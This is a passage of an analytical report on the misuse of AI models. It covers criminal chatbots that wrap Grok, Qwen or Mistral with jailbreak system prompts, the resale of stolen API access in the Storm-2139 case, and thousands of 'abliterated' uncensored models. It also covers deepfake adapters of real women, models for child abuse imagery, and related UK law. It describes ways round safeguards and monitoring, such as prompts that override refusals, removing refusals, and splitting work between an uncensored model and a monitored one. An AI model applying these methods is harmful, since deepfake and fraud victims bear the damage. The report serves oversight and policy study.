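ThreatDown, a security company, read the code that Kriminal's site sends to every visitor's browser. The code listed the site's suppliers, with links to the billing pages where its operators could top up their credit. It described xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, supplied Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for specialized tasks. When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it identified itself as Grok 4 and also output a standing prompt designed to override the safeguards of whichever model received it.

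SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the Grok finding as the strongest part of the investigation because two methods support it. They agree on the company but not quite on the model. The code lists versions of Grok 3, which could mean that the list was out of date or that the chatbot misidentified itself. Either way, the billing links are better evidence and would have been enough alone. The evidence that the site used Anthropic's Claude, which it offered for long documents at 15 cents a message, is weaker. Claude's name appears in the code, but ThreatDown couldn't tell how Kriminal got access to it, and the chatbot didn't confirm using it.

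Nobody seems to have trained a model for Kriminal. The model names in the code are the standard ones, and ThreatDown found no model of Kriminal's own. It is also unclear whether many people used the service. The seller claimed on the homepage that more than 2,300 active users had sent more than 18,400 messages, or about eight each.

### Luciferus and a leaked competitor

On 24 August 2026, researchers at Sophos, another security company, found an advertisement for Luciferus on Exploit, a hacking forum. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos couldn't verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that the service is built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. When asked for a simple remote-control program, the kind criminals install on victims' computers,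 the cheapest tier gave source code and an explanation in Russian. This shows that the service doesn't refuse such requests, but Sophos didn't run the code, so the quality of its answers is unknown.

If the model is Qwen, the seller may have trained the refusals out of it or used an uncensored copy that someone else published. The model may also not have been retrained at all, with a prompt used to bypass its refusals. Sophos's evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

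The forum advertisement also offered a private version of the model trained on the buyer's own data, priced on request. Like the expensive Xanthorox package, this is, as advertised, a customization service for criminals. The buyer's model would be trained without anyone screening the data or testing the finished model. There is no evidence that anyone has bought it, and Luciferus's website doesn't mention it.

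Another service advertised port scanning and polymorphic viruses, but neither feature existed, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). Analysts from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the service's leaked source code and found an open-weight Mistral model with a system prompt that told it to play an AI without restrictions. The model answered by retelling public articles about cybersecurity. About 200 of the more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

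The newer cases therefore support the main finding of *Malla*, that sellers add a prompt to someone else's model, which may be commercial or open. Sellers may have shifted toward open models. OpenAI's models were behind six of the seven services that Lin and colleagues identified in 2023, whereas Mistral's and Alibaba's open-weight models appear repeatedly in the newer cases. Nytheon AI, described in SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, combined several legitimate models and services under a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found uncensored models built into hundreds of malicious applications, including some for generating malicious code and child sexual abuse material. However, these are all cases that investigators happened to pick, so they can't establish each kind of model's market share.

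### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

A seller who relies on a commercial model needs accounts, and the provider keeps closing them. The seller can get around this by using other people's accounts, and the owners are billed for the use. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a "thriving black market" in API keys. Attackers collect many of these keys from poorly secured installations of open-source AI tools, where people store keys for several services in one place.

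Criminals also trade access to ordinary accounts. Red Sky Alliance, a group that shares information about cyber threats, reports that the security company Trellix saw a forum user buying Claude session cookies in bulk. A session cookie is a small file that keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who copies it may be able to use the account without a password. A seller called CheapAI advertised discounted access to commercial models with no extra filtering. Someone using a stolen account looks like the paying customer to the provider, and identity checks at sign-up don't help because the real customer has already passed them.

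The best-documented case involves a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides its members into three roles:

- *Creators* wrote the tools that made the abuse possible.
- *Providers* adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels.
- *Users* made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

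The group found customers' publicly exposed login details and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. It then resold the access with detailed instructions for making forbidden content. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* adds that the complaint concerns OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Microsoft also writes that the group "altered the capabilities" of the services, but it describes software for getting around the safeguards and doesn't accuse anyone of changing a model's weights.

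Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) classifies the suit as a trademark case. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. When the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members of the group began speculating about who the defendants were and blaming each other, and some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. One email to those lawyers alleged that a related service had more than 3,500 users and had perhaps stolen millions of dollars' worth of Azure access, but the sender was trying to get other people into trouble.

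In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but didn't name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement, which may not lead to prosecutions. The documented legal results are the injunction and the seizure, and neither establishes that the four did what Microsoft alleges.

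Storm-2139 is a real example of an attacker who steals access, a type the laboratory threat models leave out. The method took some programming but no machine learning, so checks on training jobs would not have stopped it.

### Do criminals trade prompts and access instead of building models?

Security companies often say that criminal chatbots sold as custom models are just existing models with a prompt added. The economics support this when sellers claim to have built a model from scratch. Sophos points out that doing so takes expertise, data and computing resources that most sellers don't have. WormGPT brought in roughly $16,000 a month at the height of its fame, which wouldn't pay for much of a research team. A prompt costs nothing, and buyers can't easily tell the difference. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here—And Anyone Can Subscribe* quotes Sophos executive Chester Wisniewski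 on how often scammers scam other would-be scammers.

Few sellers of criminal chatbots seem to fine-tune a model, and cost doesn't explain why. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals for less than 20 cents, which a seller could afford several thousand times over. Training must therefore add too little to be worth doing. Sellers don't need it if a prompt already gets the answers or if someone else has already published an uncensored model.

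A leaked prompt or a chatbot's description of itself can reveal that it runs on an existing model, which is enough to disprove a claim that it was built from scratch. But neither can rule out that someone gave the existing model a little extra training first. Source code or provider records might, but investigators had one or the other for only some of these services.

Some criminals do use custom-built models, according to Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*. The Record's *“WormGPT” for sale on dark web in 2025* cites Cato's view that criminals are recruiting AI experts to make them. It also includes another security executive's comment that there are hundreds of uncensored models on the dark web, including several built around popular models such as DeepSeek. However, the recruitment post reproduced in Sophos' *AI in the underground* was for a prompt engineer.

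All of this evidence comes from services that advertise, and a gang that trained a model for its own use would have no reason to advertise it. Material from inside working gangs would be more informative, and it occasionally leaks. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes seven exposed servers on which the security company SOCRadar found AI conversations belonging to affiliates of two ransomware groups, along with stolen credentials and 46 builds of their encryption software.

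More criminals could also switch from renting models to running their own. Sancho and colleagues argue that criminals stay with commercial models because the ones they could run themselves aren't good enough. Positive Technologies and ITMO now put open-weight models only 5 to 13 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. The developer of an open-weight model also can't switch off copies that other people run, and Sophos thinks Luciferus looks more stable than a service that jailbreaks a mainstream provider's model. If more sellers move to models they control, they will be able to train them more easily, and outsiders will have more trouble seeing that training.

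Nearly everyone reporting on this market has something to sell. Simonovich follows his findings with a list of security recommendations, most of which are Cato products. Sancho and colleagues mention Trend Micro's filter for AI services, and ThreatDown advertises a longer report by telling readers they have six months to prepare. Google has a different interest, since it would rather report catching Xanthorox than admit that Xanthorox ran on Gemini unnoticed.

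These interests are a good reason to discount the warnings about how dangerous the products are. They are less reason to doubt that the products are wrappers, because a powerful, purpose-built criminal model would make a better sales pitch than a rented chatbot with added instructions. ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is dangerous because it rents a leading model to anyone with $12.99. Lin and colleagues, university researchers with no security product to promote, had already found much the same kind of business in 2023.

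## People who alter open-weight models themselves

A criminal chatbot built on Grok stops working if xAI revokes the chatbot's API keys. Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory find such services by their system prompts, but criminals can host the open-weight Mixtral themselves. They don't need to know how to alter a model, because thousands of altered ones are free to download.

Most people who alter open-weight models themselves are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", "heretic" or "abliterated". These labels mean that someone has removed the model's refusals. ThreatDown found 6,644 models under much the same labels, and the two figures may come from the same count.

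### How many there are

Three larger censuses used more than labels to identify uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* inferred which models were uncensored, partly from the models and datasets their makers had built on. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched names, tags and descriptions for telltale words. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also searched by keyword, then had GPT-5 sort the results. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, gives a narrower figure.

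| Source | Counted up to | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | March 2025 | 11,598 | Models inferred to be uncensored, including some that nobody had altered |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Models matching words such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Altered models, copies, blends with other models, and 178 datasets |
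| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | "Abliterated" models only |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" |

The most recent of these figures is about half the one from March 2026, so they don't form a trend. They differ mainly in what they count. A search for "roleplay" will find some models that still refuse many requests, and a search for self-declared labels will miss any model whose maker didn't use one. 10a Labs didn't measure how often GPT-5 misclassified a model.

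Of 10a Labs' 12,360 entries, 3,471 are original altered models and 8,164 are compressed copies that other people made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. The site therefore has a few thousand distinct uncensored models, out of more than two million models of all kinds.

The altered models seem to behave as advertised. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%.

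Growth is easier to judge within a single study. WYSU reports about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and ten times as many in May 2026. In 10a Labs' data, people published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase coincided with the release of Heretic, a free tool that automates the work. Sokhansanj had seen growth slow earlier in 2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models to alter. If so, the easier method more than offset the shortage of new models.

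A few accounts do most of the distribution. According to 10a Labs, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and two of them describe themselves as part of the same team. Sokhansanj found that the top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says "top 5%", which would be about 65 accounts, and 10a Labs repeats the error.) Altering models is much less concentrated, with at least 1,055 people doing it, 61% of whom had published only one model.

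### What a download count measures

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, with no figures for about a tenth of the models. For comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads alone.

The totals in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* are higher but harder to interpret. Its average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in all. Seven ordinary models from the developers Mistral and EleutherAI account for about 73 million of these, or 40%. The original Mistral 7B, with nearly 20 million downloads, is the most popular "uncensored" model in the study. The paper includes these ordinary models on the grounds that their built-in protection is inadequate, not because anyone had removed their refusals.

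Even an accurate download total wouldn't show how many people use the models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and a program that runs on a fresh cloud machine has to download the model again. One developer with a nightly test could account for 365 downloads a year. By contrast, Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, relied on two altered models, which it needed to download only once each. Many people also get their models elsewhere. Among the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, a site for sharing code, 43% mention Ollama, a rival source of ready-to-run models, and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

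A download count is even weaker evidence of harm. A download by a novelist who wants a convincing murder scene counts the same as one by somebody planning a murder, and neither the model's developer nor Hugging Face sees what people ask the model after downloading it.

### Who makes and uses them

The models' descriptions give some idea of who they are for. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 3,446 model descriptions mentioned not-safe-for-work role-play, 2,411 mentioned sexual content, 2,369 mentioned not-safe-for-work storytelling, and only 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity. One model can appear in several groups, and a maker seeking criminal customers would have reason to write a bland description. Still, people who want erotic fiction seem to be a much bigger audience than hackers.

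Some makers of altered models are businesses. WhiteRabbitNeo publishes models for offensive cybersecurity, which can mean testing a client's defences or breaking into a stranger's network. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an altered Mistral model from the creator of the popular Dolphin series and offers it alongside mainstream models. Other makers object to refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told NPR that a very small group of companies was deciding what was acceptable, and that this created a "stifling intellectual climate".

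Weidmann also maintains that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Stokel-Walker's article. The descriptions only weakly support that claim, since they include erotic role-play, but they don't point to a mainly criminal audience either. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who worries about free distribution, accepts that security professionals use such models to investigate vulnerabilities.

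Applications are slightly better evidence of use than the models themselves. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had earlier found 229, and two security specialists who reviewed them by hand judged 14 (6%) to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. The samples come from different years, but much of the gap probably reflects how "malicious" was defined. 10a Labs' category covers fraud, malware and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine of its 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators.

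The summary of *Consiglieres in the Shadow* refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but the paper's tables list only 57, including both websites and GitHub projects. Ten of those offered help with hacking or malicious code.

Criminals know about these models. The same researchers searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings. In 20 of them, sellers promoted applications such as WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the commercial criminal chatbots, which would let people avoid the fee and the risk of being scammed. WYSU reports that when a forum user asked how to get around a model's refusals to make scam calls, another recommended Heretic. It also mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. These anecdotes show that such people are interested in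 the models, but they don't show whether the models helped them.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also reports that people made many uncensored models with hosted training tools, such as Hugging Face's AutoTrain, or on rented cloud computers. Some of these makers may therefore be open malicious customers in the sense used in this report, although the paper gives no separate figure for AutoTrain, and a customer who wants uncensored fiction is hardly a criminal. The paper recommends that these services vet training data more strictly, but that would probably just send such customers elsewhere.

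### Organizations that run their own models

The clearest institutional case is CopyCop, a covert Russian influence network that runs fictitious news websites aimed at countries including the United States, France and Ukraine. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes evidence that the network had begun hosting its own language models. The company identified two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, that CopyCop was "likely" using to write articles.

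Recorded Future attributes part of the network to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, and mentions reports that Russian military intelligence helped fund its hosting. With that support, the operator could presumably have paid for a better model. But a model with eight billion parameters is apparently good enough for propaganda, and the operator doesn't have to send every draft through an American company.

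Eventus Security describes CopyCop's new set-up as a move away from Western AI services. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, also told Axios in September 2026 that some actors had switched to open models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). The surveillance platform in Mali is one example; the government ended up running it locally on other models.

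Klein gave no number, and Anthropic has an interest in warning about open models because it sells closed ones. But Klein also admitted that banning an account may not stop the operation behind it, and the statement is more believable because that admission is unflattering to Anthropic's own enforcement.

### What a malicious customer still gains from a monitored service

If an altered model is free and nearly as good, it is hard to see why anyone would train away a hosted model's refusals. The customer would have to pay, leave a record and risk losing the account. Let *p*ₕ be the chance that the hosted model completes a harmful task and *p*ₒ the chance that the best free model does. If success is worth *v* to the customer and the hosted service costs *k* more, counting the risk of getting caught, the service is worth using only when

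(*p*ₕ − *p*ₒ) · *v* > *k*.

For a scam message or a fake news article, both chances are close to 1, so the left side is close to zero. Even weak monitoring should then send a well-informed fraudster elsewhere. The fraud may still go ahead, but the provider will no longer be able to see it.

The usual reply is that the strongest closed models are still ahead, which matters for difficult tasks. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and cited by WYSU, puts open-weight models less than a year behind. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate a similar gap of 5 to 13 months for hacking tasks.

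A gap of a few months can matter in cybersecurity. In May 2026, WYSU said the most advanced closed models were only starting to get good at writing code that exploits software flaws. In September, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request when its safety restrictions were removed.

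A self-hoster can retry a failed task as often as their hardware allows without a provider noticing. If attempts succeeded independently 12% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails on a difficult flaw will probably fail on it again. Even so, a low success rate protects potential victims less when nobody limits the number of tries.

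Hardware requirements are a better reason to doubt that free models are a full substitute. The largest open-weight models may need rented cloud computers, while the most common size in Sokhansanj's census was about eight billion weights. Most uncensored models are therefore closer to CopyCop's than to the best open-weight models. But people without the hardware can pay to use a hosted model. Venice.ai charges $0.20 for a million tokens (word fragments) of input to one of its uncensored models, and the model it commissioned reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests.

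The reply also works better for renting a model than for training one, since the closed models that customers can train are mostly older. If open models are less than a year behind, someone who removed the refusals from Claude 3 Haiku, which is more than two years old, would probably end up with a worse model than they could download for free. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is a more tempting target because it is much newer. Anyone who needs the best closed model would have to rephrase requests or steal access, since its provider probably doesn't let customers train it.

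An abuser can also use an uncensored model and a safeguarded one together. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers wrote basic malware with an uncensored model, then refined it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. The uncensored model did the part that a monitored model would refuse, and the remaining work may have looked like ordinary programming. A provider that watches only for blatant requests would miss such a customer, who doesn't need to train away any refusals.

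### Hugging Face's rules and their enforcement

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* treats uploading an uncensored model as a violation in itself. Stokel-Walker reads the policy more narrowly, because someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for an attack. The narrower reading seems closer to the policy's wording, and it allows most of the models in these censuses.

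Hugging Face's policy also requires people to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. An uncensored language model could arguably generate either, so a strict moderator could remove many such models under this clause. Hugging Face can take down content and suspend accounts, and it has reserved some discretion over cases the policy doesn't name.

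Enforcement looks patchy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face relied on user reports instead of searching for uncensored models. About 16.5% of the models in that study had a "not for all audiences" label, which warns visitors but leaves the model available. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. In November, the same developer still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site and claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account was offering a version it described as built for offensive cybersecurity and tested on generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

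Removing a model may achieve little once other people have copied it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a third of the models it studied on at least one of five other hosting sites. 10a Labs suggests that changes affecting the three accounts behind most of the copies would have more effect than action against individual makers. That would probably cause some disruption, but the accounts are prominent because they are convenient, and the copying is largely automated, so somebody else could take it over. One of the three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, though 10a Labs doesn't say whether the company or the owner removed it. Weidmann is making sure that people can still get Heretic if the big platforms ban altered models.

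Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" and would like a middle way, in which people could customize models without removing nearly all their limits. Hosts would still have to decide which limits to keep. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* puts consent at the centre of the company's approach, including consent to how a model represents someone's identity. That helps a moderator judge a model that makes sexual images of a real person, but it is little help with a text model that will write ransomware for anyone who asks.

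## Image and voice models trained on real people

Consent matters most with image and voice models, because people often use them to imitate a specific person. A stranger can copy a woman's photographs from Instagram, train an adapter on them and generate any number of new pictures of her. This is the best-documented abuse of customization by training. Company ban reports and investigations of criminal chatbots contain no confirmed case of someone using a provider's training service to remove a model's refusals. By contrast, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted more than 34,000 image models of real people on a single website, each of which had to be trained.

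The record is weaker on where the training took place and on what people did with the models afterwards.

### How an adapter learns a face from a few pictures

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, learns from an enormous collection of captioned pictures. Software adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. After training, the model can turn pure noise into a new image that follows a written description. It has also learned what faces look like in general, including how they change with angle, expression and lighting.

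An adapter for one person only has to learn how that person's face differs from others and connect the difference with a name. A few pictures can be enough because the original model has already learned what faces look like in general. The original model also supplies the pose, clothes and setting, so the person can appear in scenes that none of the training pictures show. If the original model can produce nudity, an adapter trained only on innocent portraits can therefore be used to make sexual images of the person.

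Some of the most popular adapters that Hawkins and colleagues looked at used around 200 pictures of a person, but many used as few as 20. One video tutorial promises results in 15 minutes on a graphics card that a well-equipped gaming computer might have.

### Counting the models

Most of the models in the study were on Civitai, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Hawkins and colleagues used the site's programming interface to collect every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found that this tag almost always meant a photorealistic likeness of a real person. The 34,439 models they collected had 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four-fifths were also tagged as LoRA adapters.

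The average model had about 430 downloads, but the top 100 accounted for nearly a tenth of the total. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such a model, half had shared only one, and one user had uploaded 975. Earning money from tips doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since all the models together had earned about $1,500 in Civitai's currency, Buzz, or roughly four cents each.

The targets were overwhelmingly women. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Nearly half depicted people who work in film and television, a quarter depicted musicians, and the rest were mostly of adult performers and internet personalities. Some of the less downloaded models depicted people who could hardly be called celebrities. More than 1,000 models had tags connecting their subjects with Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers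 there.

The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models depict women, comes from a smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" (a newer family of open image models from Black Forest Labs) in their names. They dropped the rarely downloaded ones and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. The table shows how many were meant to depict real people.

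| Model family | On Hugging Face | On Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The 96% figure applies to these 2,081 models. In the larger collection, about a fifth of the models had a tag for the subject's sex. Of those, 6,883 were tagged female and 99 male, so the imbalance there may be just as great.

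The table also shows how popular Flux was for this purpose. It came out in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models jumped that month. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters on Civitai were of real people.

The number of models intended for sexual images is harder to determine. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the more explicit tags. Some uploaders were still explicit, including one who described a model of an adult performer as trained on an "nsfw dataset". Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images for ethical reasons, so they couldn't check what the models produced.

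### Paying someone else to do the training

People who couldn't train an adapter could commission one on Civitai by posting a "bounty", a request that offered a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, for the best entry. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter, so most buyers wanted something they could reuse. The share of requests with sexual or other adult content rose steadily and passed half in September 2024.

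Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to find bounties requesting likenesses of real people, then had a human annotator check each one. The check confirmed 323 requests, or 6.7% of all bounties. Women were the subject of 289 and men of 31. Only 24 were openly for adult material. Ghosh and colleagues also quote the 96% figure as though it covered all of the nearly 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues found.

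That last number is probably too low. OpenAI's models refused to process the most explicit example pictures, so for bounties that Civitai had rated as adult, the researchers could give GPT-4.1 only the title and description. Someone could also include only non-explicit examples when requesting an adapter, then use it for something else.

Adult bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, although comments suggest that some buyers paid more privately. Users who were willing to wait could therefore commission an adapter for a few dollars, without any technical skill.

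Some requesters evidently knew that consent was an issue. In three cases the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the pictures showed their wife. Nobody on the site had a way to check, and the woman pictured may not have known about the request.

Civitai's standard notice for requests involving real people allowed only non-sexual, non-commercial use and let the person depicted ask for removal. It appeared on 86% of the non-adult requests but only 58% of the adult ones, where it was most needed.

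### Where the training happened

Civitai stored adapters that people had made elsewhere, generated images with them for a fee, and sold training on its own servers. Its competitor Tensor.Art offered a similar combination. Both were full customization services, where a customer could go from a folder of photographs to finished fakes without leaving the site.

Neither Hawkins and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues report how many of the models were trained on a hosted service. Hawkins and colleagues stress how easily people can train models at home, which makes them self-hosters. The counts therefore show that many people have abused customization by training, but not that most of the models came from hosted training services.

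The published rules also dealt mainly with what appeared on the sites. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Civitai prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", but it allowed a model of a real person if the pictures advertising it followed that rule. The rules effectively did not cover what people generated after downloading the model. Hugging Face was stricter and prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. It was still hosting nearly 200 models of real people in December 2024, and the researchers found that none of their descriptions mentioned consent.

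### Payment companies and Civitai's ban

Civitai tightened its rules on real people in stages, and payment companies had a lot to do with it.

- In August 2024 it banned bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued anyway.
- In spring 2025 it stopped creators from earning money on real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes pressure from payment processors behind these changes.
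- In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, customers could no longer buy Buzz by card from 23 May.
- That same month, it banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

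An earlier 404 Media article, *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn*, found that the payment processor Stripe was handling Civitai's payments despite its own rule against adult content. When a processor did later act, it gave Civitai a much stronger reason to change than complaints from people in the pictures had.

The ban moved many of the models to other sites. Some creators went to Tensor.Art, which "temporarily" restricted celebrity and pornographic models in July 2025, again because of payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Users also re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one-seventh of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai.

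The ban probably reduced casual use. Civitai had offered search tags, user ratings, paid commissions and image generation in one place, and a collection of files on Hugging Face is less convenient. But nobody has published download figures from before and after the ban to show how large the effect was, and people who had already downloaded an adapter could keep using it.

### Models adapted to produce child abuse imagery

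The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, is one of the few organizations that can study this form of abuse directly, because it has legal permission to examine child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images for which the analysts recorded the child's sex.

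The growth rate depends heavily on what one counts:

- The number of AI-generated images and videos rose by 14%, according to the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).
- The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).
- The number of videos rose by 26,385%, from 13 to 3,443.

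The last percentage is so large mainly because there were only 13 videos in 2024. If the total of 8,029 includes the videos, as it appears to, then the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders may have moved from pictures to video as the tools improved. The number of children affected also differs from the number of images and videos, since the charity's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets depicting the same child.

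These figures count images and don't show how many came from specially trained models. Evidence about the models themselves is fragmentary. On one dark web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models, some of which imitated identified victims of abuse. They also found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. No estimate of the total exists, because people also keep such models on their own devices and exchange them over encrypted networks.

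The IWF reports that these offenders still prefer open models. Some of their forums advise against cloud services or ban members who use them, for fear that a company's records could identify someone. Monitoring therefore seems to deter at least the cautious offenders.

Sites that host models can still reduce abuse. Civitai told the child-safety organization Thorn that it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse imagery. Hawkins and colleagues found tens of thousands of models of adults on the site, but none designed to produce photorealistic depictions of minors. Civitai blocked child abuse models before outsiders could see them, but left most models of adults in place until 2025.

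### UK law on the models

Creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse (CSA) images is illegal in the UK even if AI generated them, but until recently no offence covered models adapted to generate such images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, makes it a crime throughout the UK to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

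The definition includes programs, electronic information and services that someone has made or adapted for creating such images. An adapter file should qualify, but a general image model that an offender could misuse should not, and the government confirms in its factsheet that it isn't targeting AI developers. A site that unknowingly stores an illegal model commits no offence if it removes the model promptly after finding out. This gives sites a reason to respond quickly to reports, but not much reason to search for illegal models themselves.

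The new offence may not apply yet. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the first commencement regulations brought only certain parts of the Act into force on 29 June. In late August, the official text still marked the sections on image generators as awaiting a start date, which ministers set by regulation.

Adults also have some new protection. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. A person in England who commissioned an explicit fake through a bounty would now risk prosecution. It is less clear whether commissioning an adapter is an offence, because an adapter isn't itself an image.

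The 2026 Act also targets "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. In October the Home Office published guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). An adapter that reproduces a woman's face, and that its maker advertises with ordinary portraits, would be a harder case for prosecutors than an app sold for undressing people. The adapter produces intimate images only when a user combines it with another model and asks for them.

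### The New Hampshire robocall

In the best-known voice case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted ordering the call. He said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the call.

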